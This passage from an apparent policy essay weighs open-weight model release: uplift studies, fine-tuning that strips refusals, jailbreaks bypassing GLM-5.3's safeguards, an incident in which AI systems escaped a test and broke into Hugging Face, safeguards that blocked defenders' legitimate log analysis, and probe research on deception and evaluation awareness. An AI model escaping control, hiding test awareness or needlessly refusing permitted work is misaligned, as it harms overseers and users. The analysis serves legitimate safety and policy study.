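The participants used closed models, and open ones lag behind those. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of six to 12 months, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking. On those figures, the trial is a reasonable guide to the open models of early 2026, but it was out of date by June. That month, Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's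 GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which is newer than any model the participants used.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They point to newer models with special training in biology, which make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and to software that could connect a model to automated laboratory equipment. Users are also getting better at working with chatbots. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and a real attacker would have to overcome the obstacles to getting both.

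A trial with beginners also doesn't measure how much a model helps experts. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers often don't say which attacker they have in mind, and proposes that they specify the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time before testing. He notes that in February 2026, the month Hong and colleagues published, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such programmes employ trained scientists, who can spot a wrong DNA sequence that would delay a beginner by a week.

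### Making an open model as dangerous as possible

People may also change an open model after downloading it. They have already disabled the safeguards on thousands of open text models, and Casper and colleagues explain that they can also teach a model new harmful skills. A developer who tests only the original version may therefore underestimate the risk.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, dealt with this by attacking gpt-oss before their employer, OpenAI, published its weights. The team imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, and its refusals fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. They then trained it to be as good as possible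 at biology, with access to a web browser, and separately at hacking exercises.

They compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, and with the leading open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", its label for a model that could, among other things, give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Among the open models, the altered gpt-oss was usually the best at biology, though often by a small margin. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

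According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know before publishing whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" level and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI answered no to both and published the weights. On the second question, another open model already scored at or near the model's level on most tests.

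The comparison with other open models, if anything, overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same harmful training. They acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do. The comparison with o3 is more favorable to gpt-oss. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the model, but a real attacker would have faced refusals, monitoring and the risk of losing the account. A downloadable model slightly weaker than o3 without refusals could therefore be more useful to an attacker than the o3 that OpenAI sold.

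### GLM-5.3 and the return of the question

A year later, it was harder to claim that an open model added little to what hackers already had. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights around the end of the month. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

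Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it could build a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) without human help, as could Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, although they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

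Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so outside tests matter. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

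Z.ai's own figures are consistent with this. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at 83.8. On a test of exploiting them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0.

The reporters Baptista and Chen write that when Z.ai announced the model, it said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. This can be reconciled with Anthropic's findings because screening and monitoring are separate software, which Casper and colleagues point out anyone running a downloaded model can leave out. Only the training is in the weights, and people can get round it with tricks or undo it with more training.

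Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, thought the alarm was exaggerated. In early October, more than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk", meaning a faster rise in cyberattacks, not in AI capabilities. A rush of critical software flaws followed, which people began to call "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for what was coming.

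Lambert also argued that finding a flaw is only one of several steps that must all work before it causes harm. For example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser that would let a malicious website copy files from a visitor's computer. A criminal would still have to set up the website and get people to visit it.

The scarcity of reported attacks in September and the many incidents in October don't settle whether open models add much beyond search and existing models. Blanco reports that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, but attribution is hard because a downloaded model leaves no logs with its developer. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list a run of incidents up to late November, including the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's loss of $6.34 billion in assets. They don't trace these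 incidents to open models, and some, such as a failed router upgrade, were not attacks.

### The same model against four comparisons

The tests of GLM-5.3 support quite different verdicts, depending on what one compares it with.

| GLM-5.3 compared with | Evidence | What it adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | GLM-5.3 can build a working exploit by itself | A great deal |
| The ability of a leading closed model, ignoring safeguards | 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview | Nothing new |
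| Closed models with their safeguards on | Simple tricks worked 64–100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and failed on Claude | A great deal |
| Z.ai's previous open model | More than double the ability to develop attack code | A sizeable step |

The second and third rows both come from Anthropic's tests. Critics of the release can cite the safeguards, and defenders can cite the near tie with Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was restricted, and criminals had no access to it. Its existence shows that AI could do such things but doesn't show that an attacker already had that capability.

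For a decision about misuse, the sensible comparison is with whatever the particular attacker could have used on the day of the release. That includes closed models, with their safeguards judged by how well they work in practice. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one of those models were as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, the gap in the third row would be smaller than Anthropic's figures suggest.

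How much an open model adds may change over time. An attacker who depends on a jailbreak may lose it when the company fixes the model, while a downloaded model keeps working. Testing both on a single day can't show this difference. The right comparison also depends on the attacker. A government that can train its own models may gain nothing from GLM-5.3, while a small gang that has never had anything better than a search engine and the free tools Kapoor and colleagues describe may gain a lot.

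### Ten releases that each add a little

Comparing each model with the last open one lets small increases in risk accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues have warned. An invented series of releases shows how quickly. As in the earlier hospital example, one attempt in a hundred succeeds at first, and the expected harm is $100 million a year. Ten developers then publish one model each, and each model makes success 15 per cent more likely than the previous one did. A regulator blocks any release that adds more than 20 per cent to the harm possible with the models already in circulation.

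| After release | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Increase over the last release | Increase since before the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15% | $115m | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.32% | $132m | 15% | 32% |
| 4 | 1.75% | $175m | 15% | 75% |
| 5 | 2.01% | $201m | 15% | 101% |
| 8 | 3.06% | $306m | 15% | 206% |
| 10 | 4.05% | $405m | 15% | 305% |

Each release passes, but together they quadruple the harm. Trials with volunteers would probably not detect the increase either. If a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would usually miss a doubling of the odds, it has very little chance of detecting a 15 per cent rise. Ten such trials in a row could each find no significant difference.

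The regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with the world before the first release. If it blocked anything that more than doubled the original harm, it would stop the fifth model. Kapoor and colleagues' procedure is closer to this comparison than OpenAI's question about gpt-oss was, because its second and third steps require estimating the risks and defences that would exist without any open models.

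The fifth developer would have a fair complaint if the regulator blocked her model. The harm already stands at $175 million, her model would add only $26 million, and the regulator let four others take the same proportional step. Blocking her model wouldn't take theirs off the internet. She is right to compare her model with the last open one, since that measures what her own decision changes. But the regulator is setting a rule for all ten developers, so it should count all ten steps.

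Her decision also affects later ones. If she holds back, the sixth model will be 32 per cent above the best one in circulation, and the regulator's original rule will block it. One refusal can stop the series unless somebody publishes a model in between.

Another reply is that defenders also improve. Suppose that after each of the ten releases they cut the damage from every successful attack by 10 per cent. The harm then ends up at $141 million a year instead of $405 million. But if defenders had made the same improvements without any releases, the harm would have fallen to $35 million, so the releases still multiply it by about four. This reply works only to the extent that the releases cause the better defences. Showing that they do requires evidence about defenders, which a comparison with the last open model cannot provide.

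### Why the comparison with search misses acceleration

The argument answers the misuse hazard where its premise holds. If attackers do no better with the new model than with what they already have, and no more of them try, the expected harm stays the same. The laboratory trial supports part of that premise for beginners in biology using mid-2025 models, though with a wide margin of error. OpenAI's study supports it for gpt-oss compared with other open models of its time. For hacking with GLM-5.3, the evidence is against it in every comparison except the one with closed models stripped of their safeguards.

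Comparing open models with search provides no evidence about acceleration. An AI laboratory wants to learn from a release how the developer got its results, which methods are worth copying, and whether it can start its own training from the published weights. A search engine can't replace those weights or find a method that nobody has published. As with the invented Experimenter, even an uplift trial that found no effect would therefore leave the question of acceleration open.

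noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement of the model: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Post-training is the further training that a developer gives a model after the long and expensive first stage, and Z.ai added that the new model had the same base as GLM-5.2. The company reported a 50 per cent improvement on its own coding test, according to eWeek. A rival who believes this learns that a base model like the one behind GLM-5.2 had a lot of unused potential, and that it may be possible to make large gains without paying for a new one. In Bostrom's terms that is an idea hazard, though it would not help someone planning to break into a hospital. The hazard would exist even if Z.ai had never published the new weights.

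Comparing open models with existing models is more relevant to acceleration, since laboratories use existing models too. But the comparison would have to cover what AI developers need, which scores in virology or hacking don't measure. Kapoor and colleagues limited their procedure to deliberate misuse, set aside what they called speculative scenarios of AI takeover, and counted faster innovation among the benefits of openness. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of their tests because gpt-oss was not close to a high level of ability in that area and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that. This was a reasonable judgement about what gpt-oss could do for AI research in 2025, but it didn't cover what other developers could learn from having the model.

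## Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

Even a release that gives attackers a new capability could reduce the harm they do, if defenders gain more from it. A hospital might use an open model to find a flaw in its network before a ransomware gang does. Advocates of open weights make this argument mostly about computer security, where whoever finds a flaw can exploit it or repair it. Scholars of international relations call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. In software, this balance depends on how quickly people repair the flaws they find, how many systems stay unrepaired, and who can afford to run the model.

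### What defenders do with an open model

Defenders can use a model to search their code for flaws, rehearse attacks on a copy of their network, and check logs for traces of an intruder. Closed models can do this too, but defenders who have a model's weights can run it on their own machines. They then don't have to send passwords or customers' records to a provider, and no provider can refuse the work or withdraw the service.

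The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face became the standard example of an open model helping defenders. The intruders were the OpenAI systems that had escaped from a test, although Hugging Face didn't yet know this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). After an alert system that uses a language model flagged the intrusion, staff had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. None of the credentials in the log left the company.

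Nvidia and more than 100 other organisations cited the incident when they founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, which shares open security tools. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack "and contain the intrusion". But Hugging Face credits the model only with the analysis, and lists containment work such as rebuilding machines and replacing credentials separately. It also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

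A provider could also solve the problem of refusals by vetting its customers. Anthropic has a programme that lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. If Hugging Face had enrolled beforehand, the analysis might not have been refused, but the company would still have had to send its stolen credentials to another firm in the middle of an attack. Privacy is therefore a more lasting reason than refusals to want the weights.

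The Alliance wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among its founders. Much of what the members contribute is not model weights. HPE works on ways to verify the identity of AI agents, Hugging Face contributed a safe file format, and IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed patches. Companies could share all of these even if the most dangerous models stayed closed.

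### More effort on both sides

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, it may seem that the gains should cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed why they may not. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a system, and let *A* and *D* be the numbers that the attackers and the defenders find. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number that attackers can use is

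usable flaws = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*).

The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody introduces new flaws, and that a flaw is useless to attackers once defenders have found it. In practice defenders also have to repair the flaw. Multiplying *D* by *r*, the share of found flaws that defenders repair in time, accounts for this. The table gives the results for a hypothetical system with 100 flaws that both sides are equally good at finding.

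| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair everything they find | Usable flaws if they repair 30% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 23.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 42.5 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 58.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 70 |

If defenders can eventually repair every flaw, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is easy to walk round, so finishing it much more than doubles its value. Their shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks AI will eventually make it feasible to find and patch every flaw in a piece of software.

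If defenders repair only 30 per cent of the flaws they find, better tools never reach the later stage, where further improvements help defenders. The number of flaws attackers can use peaks when each side finds *N*/(2*r*) flaws, where *N* is the total number of flaws and *r* is the share of found flaws that defenders repair. If *r* is less than half, *N*/(2*r*) is larger than *N*. Neither side can find that many flaws, so every improvement in the tools helps attackers.

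Assuming that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently may underestimate defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may overlap more than human experts do in the flaws they find, which favours defenders. If both sides run the same open model, the overlap should be large. A company that scans its code first and repairs it quickly would remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found with the model. Companies that never run the model don't get this protection.

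### What each side could already do

A release may also help one side more because the other side already has a similar tool. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where someone would have got the knowledge even without its publication. Suppose a new open model lets anyone find 60 of the same 100 flaws, people without such a model find 10, and defenders repair everything they find.

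| Who already has a model this good | Usable flaws before the release | Usable flaws after it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 24 |
| Attackers only | 54 | 24 |
| Defenders only | 4 | 24 |

The same release more than halves the danger in one case and multiplies it by six in another. People who say defenders need open models because attackers already have powerful ones are describing the middle row. Whether that row applies depends on the attacker, so this argument needs the same evidence as the argument that open models add little.

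Shevlane and Dafoe also explain why publishing flaws has a good record in computer security. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Other people might well have found the flaw anyway. Flaws in physical security are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. In the 1960s, advice on enriching uranium would have helped countries destroy each other's cities without helping them protect their own.

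Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that AI was like software in this respect. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in "a significant fraction of cases".

Models that look for software flaws are partly an exception to their warning, because programmers can patch the flaws. But vendors need time to write patches, so the software industry usually allows 90 days between finding a flaw and disclosing it. Publishing a model that can find thousands of flaws immediately gives everyone the means to find them, when the vendors may not know that most of them exist.

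### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing provides the best evidence on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws AI finds. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

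Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that about 91 per cent were real, although some were less serious than the model had estimated. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

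That is a repair rate of 14 per cent, but much of the usual 90-day period still remained at the time of the count, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches that projects released without an announcement. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers using Anthropic's security tool with a less capable model patched more than 2,100 flaws.

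The fix rate for open-source software still looked poor in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells security data, also noted that the widely used project curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) drew the same conclusion from the count.

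Dividing 217 by 37,966 does not give a repair rate, because Anthropic's total in May included thousands of possible flaws that nobody had yet checked or reported, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they don't know about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own software, the repair never appears in the record. VulnCheck's count is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing's overall results, though it is good evidence that repairs to open-source software lag far behind discovery.

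Volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript, the programming language behind most websites. The group that catalogues flaws for many JavaScript projects stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October so that people could rest (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). It still published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly total so far. No emergency occurred during the break, but volunteers who need three weeks off will gain little from a model that produces more reports for them to handle.

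AI can help with repairs too, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, but people still have to check those patches and users have to install them. In the earlier table, a large company that repairs its own code may belong in the middle column, where better tools eventually favour defenders. Software that depends on tired volunteers is closer to the last column, where widely releasing a better tool for finding flaws helps attackers more.

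### Four to seven months to prepare

Defenders who can use the best closed models have a head start until attackers can download something similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put open models' lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI estimated the lag by finding which older closed models performed about as well as the newest open ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show how a model would do against a well-run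 security team. AISI also did little to tune the open models for the tasks, so the results slightly understate what those models can do.

Four months is enough time to fix a single flaw, since the usual disclosure period is 90 days, but it may not be enough for a backlog of thousands. The lag is also an average, so a single release can beat it. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came within a few successes of it on Anthropic's exploit test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would match the jump Mythos Preview represented.

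The head start also goes only to people with access to the closed models. A town council waiting for an open model gets that model on the same day as criminals.

### Who can afford to run the model

In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in April soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert argued that an attacker would need more than the weights to reproduce the model's ability to find flaws. The attacker would also need enough computing power to run the model and software that gives it suitable tools. Lambert guessed that a model of that size would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of around $10,000 a day. An open Mythos would therefore make the best attackers stronger, but it would not give the same abilities to everyone with an internet connection.

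Lambert called his figures rough, and he accepted that hacking might become a red line beyond which publishing a model is hard to justify. His argument gives good reason to expect fewer casual attackers. But the same cost also keeps out defenders, such as a volunteer who maintains a free software library and can't treat $10,000 a day as an investment the way a ransomware gang can.

Some open models are much cheaper to use than that. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models. But those prices are for running the model on someone else's computers, so a defender gives up the privacy that Hugging Face valued, and an attacker may leave a record with the provider. Either would need their own hardware to keep their work secret.

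Many countries have little AI hardware. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of them offer the chips AI needs. Gomes sees open weights as one of the few ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity, because smaller versions can run on ordinary servers. If access is restricted and no supervised alternative exists, Gomes expects people to turn to unsupervised ones. This is a serious argument for openness, but a smaller version will probably miss flaws that the full model finds. An attacker with better hardware would keep an advantage even though both sides downloaded the same release.

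### Giving chosen defenders the model first

Project Glasswing is an alternative to open release that tries to give defenders the new model while keeping it from attackers. The number of usable flaws is lowest when only defenders have the model. Simon Willison, a programmer who does not work for Anthropic, found the restriction justified in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

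An obvious objection is that most defenders are not on the list. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also said that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If there were only 200,000, the 200 or so partners would be one in a thousand. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, one researcher said it was still a "huge, open question" how much people with fewer resources would benefit.

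Anthropic answers that a few repairs can protect many people. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, even if they have never heard of Glasswing. Anthropic chose partners partly for this reason, and estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux Foundation welcomed the project as a way to give open-source maintainers tools that only rich organisations used to have.

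Shared repairs don't help with flaws that only one organisation has, though. A hospital may have an old booking system that nobody else uses, or may have left a password unchanged, and no partner will fix these for it. Shared repairs also don't help a company that needs to read its own logs during an attack.

Dependence on one provider is another weakness. Lambert called it untenable to rely on a single private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. Governments can also cut off access to a provider's models, as the US government did when it used export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice on the company's site. Defenders who have already downloaded an open model can keep using it even if a company or government later withdraws access.

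Anthropic always meant the restriction to be temporary. It planned to release models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, but admitted that safeguards both strong and precise would be hard to build. Hugging Face's experience shows that imprecise safeguards hurt defenders, because they may block an honest analyst who sends the same commands as an attacker.

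The two designs can also work together, and organisations such as Cisco and Microsoft belong to both Glasswing and the Alliance. A developer could give a new model to vetted defenders, wait until they have fixed most of the flaws it finds, and then publish the weights. Judging by open-source projects, that wait might be longer than four to seven months. The plan would fail if a rival published a similar model first.

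### Why biology is different

In Anthropic's reply to the coalition, Amodei worried that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He thought defence would take years even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme to develop and deliver COVID-19 vaccines.

The theory partly supports his worry. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but they identified a condition that helps defenders win in the long run. Defenders must be able to cover every weak point, and full coverage must work. Missile defence probably fails this condition. Each interceptor may miss, and a ship cannot fill the sky with them, so extra missiles on both sides favour the attacker. Defending against a pandemic poses a similar problem. The weak points are people, and defenders would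 have to reach billions of them, while some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine.

Someone who favours openness in biology has two good replies. First, an attack may not be quick either. Nearly all the beginners who used AI in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial failed, although Amodei was describing what a future model might do. Second, some defences don't have to wait for a vaccine. Masks and clean indoor air reduce the spread of even new airborne viruses. Shevlane and Dafoe also accept that publication may be worthwhile if an effective treatment can follow within a reasonable time.

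These replies make it seem less certain that a pandemic would overwhelm its defenders, but neither shows that publishing weights would help them. The first amounts to the argument that models add little. As for the second, a city that wants cleaner air in its schools needs money and engineers much more than a language model. Vaccine researchers might benefit from a powerful model, but there are far fewer of them than organisations with computers to defend, and a developer can check who they are. Vetted access is therefore more practical for them than for software defenders, except perhaps for scientists in countries that an American company will not serve.

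In the misuse chain, an open model can reduce an attacker's chance of success (*p*) by helping defenders fix flaws, and it can reduce the damage (*D*) by helping them respond faster. It can also raise *p* and the number of people who try (*N*) by helping attackers. The help to defenders may outweigh the help to attackers when a company has its own programmers and its attackers already have good models, and the argument then partly answers the misuse hazard. For software that volunteers are slow to fix, attackers probably gain more at present. In biology, the argument does not answer the hazard, and at most it offers medical research as a benefit to weigh against it.

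### Keeping pace with attackers

In its statement, NVIDIA calls for defenders everywhere to have "open, frontier tools", because an older model may miss a flaw that a newer one finds. Giving defenders frontier models makes sense for security, but releasing those models openly could add to acceleration.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, not a specialised security tool. In Interconnects, Lambert guessed that a developer could produce most of its hacking ability by training a model to be superhuman at writing code. AI laboratories also want such a model, because they build their own systems by writing code. If governments promised defenders an open equivalent of every new hacking model, they would also promise every laboratory an open equivalent of a leading coding model. This would raise the pace of capabilities work (*c* in the acceleration chain) by however much laboratories can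 gain from the weights.

Releasing open models for defense can also create demand for more releases. Defenders ask for a stronger open model because attackers have improved, attackers download it too, and defenders then need the next one. Withholding models would remove the part of this cycle that releases cause, but not all of it, because governments can train their own models and criminals can trick closed ones.

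Hugging Face's experience is weak evidence that defenders need open models at the frontier. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs, even though it was months behind the best closed models. Finding flaws before attackers do is harder, and having the strongest model matters more for that work. Defenders could use older open models for private work and get vetted access to the newest closed models to find flaws. This would meet much of the need without publishing frontier models, but defenders would still depend on a few providers, a dependence the Alliance objects to.

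Better defences might also reduce the harm from a loss of control. A more secure network might have stopped the AI systems that broke into Hugging Face. Securing networks is part of the safety work that has to finish before AI becomes dangerous, and good open models could help defenders speed it up (*s*). In the earlier example, however, safety work had to speed up by more than capabilities work to preserve the time left to react. Patching software is only one part of safety work, and it doesn't help anyone find out whether a new model will behave as its developers intend.

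## Do open models help safety research enough to justify release?

Safety researchers study whether a new model will behave as its developers intend, and many of them don't work for the company that built it. Supporters of open weights say these outsiders need the weights because they can't learn enough from the model's answers alone. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes a growing number of people who see openness "as a benefit to safety, rather than a risk". A release can be both, so the question is whether it helps safety research enough to justify the danger.

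### What researchers can do with the weights

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a closed model. With black-box access, researchers can send the model requests and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some information about its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets chosen researchers inspect or fine-tune the model's internals while the company keeps the weights. Most outside evaluators get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Someone who downloads an open model can do all of this without asking anybody.

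Researchers inspect a model's internals mostly by reading its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They look for patterns in these numbers that accompany a behaviour such as deception, and build a simple detector, called a probe, for each pattern. They can also "steer" the model by adding the pattern to its activations to see whether its behaviour changes. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used both methods on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to study deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes.

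*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies these methods to models' ability to recognise safety tests, which undermines the tests because a model may behave better in them than it would in ordinary use. The researchers built probes for this recognition in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and separately scored how far the models' written answers revealed it. With black-box access, they could have read only the answers and would have missed a model that recognised the test without mentioning it.

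An open model can help researchers study a closed one. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Google's Gemini at work through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and used a probe to read GLM's activations. When set to raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the transcripts in which Gemini had falsified something. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. The probe detects how GLM represents falsification, so it can't show what happened inside Gemini.

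Fine-tuning lets researchers cause a fault deliberately and study it. In emergent misalignment, a model given further training on a narrow subject starts to misbehave on unrelated ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three such models, one trained on medicine, one on finance and one on sport. On 168 prompts outside their subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares models' activations before and after the narrow training. The earlier activations could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards, which might one day let developers spot the risk of misalignment before training starts.

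Fine-tuning doesn't always require the weights. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used companies' own fine-tuning interfaces. But researchers could not have compared the activations through an interface that returns only answers.

Researchers also need to be able to repeat an experiment on a model that hasn't changed. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 per cent relied on at least one version that the company had since marked for retirement, and about a third relied on one it had already switched off. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been switched off. Dong and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models.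 None was fully reproduced, partly because models had been retired.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the cost

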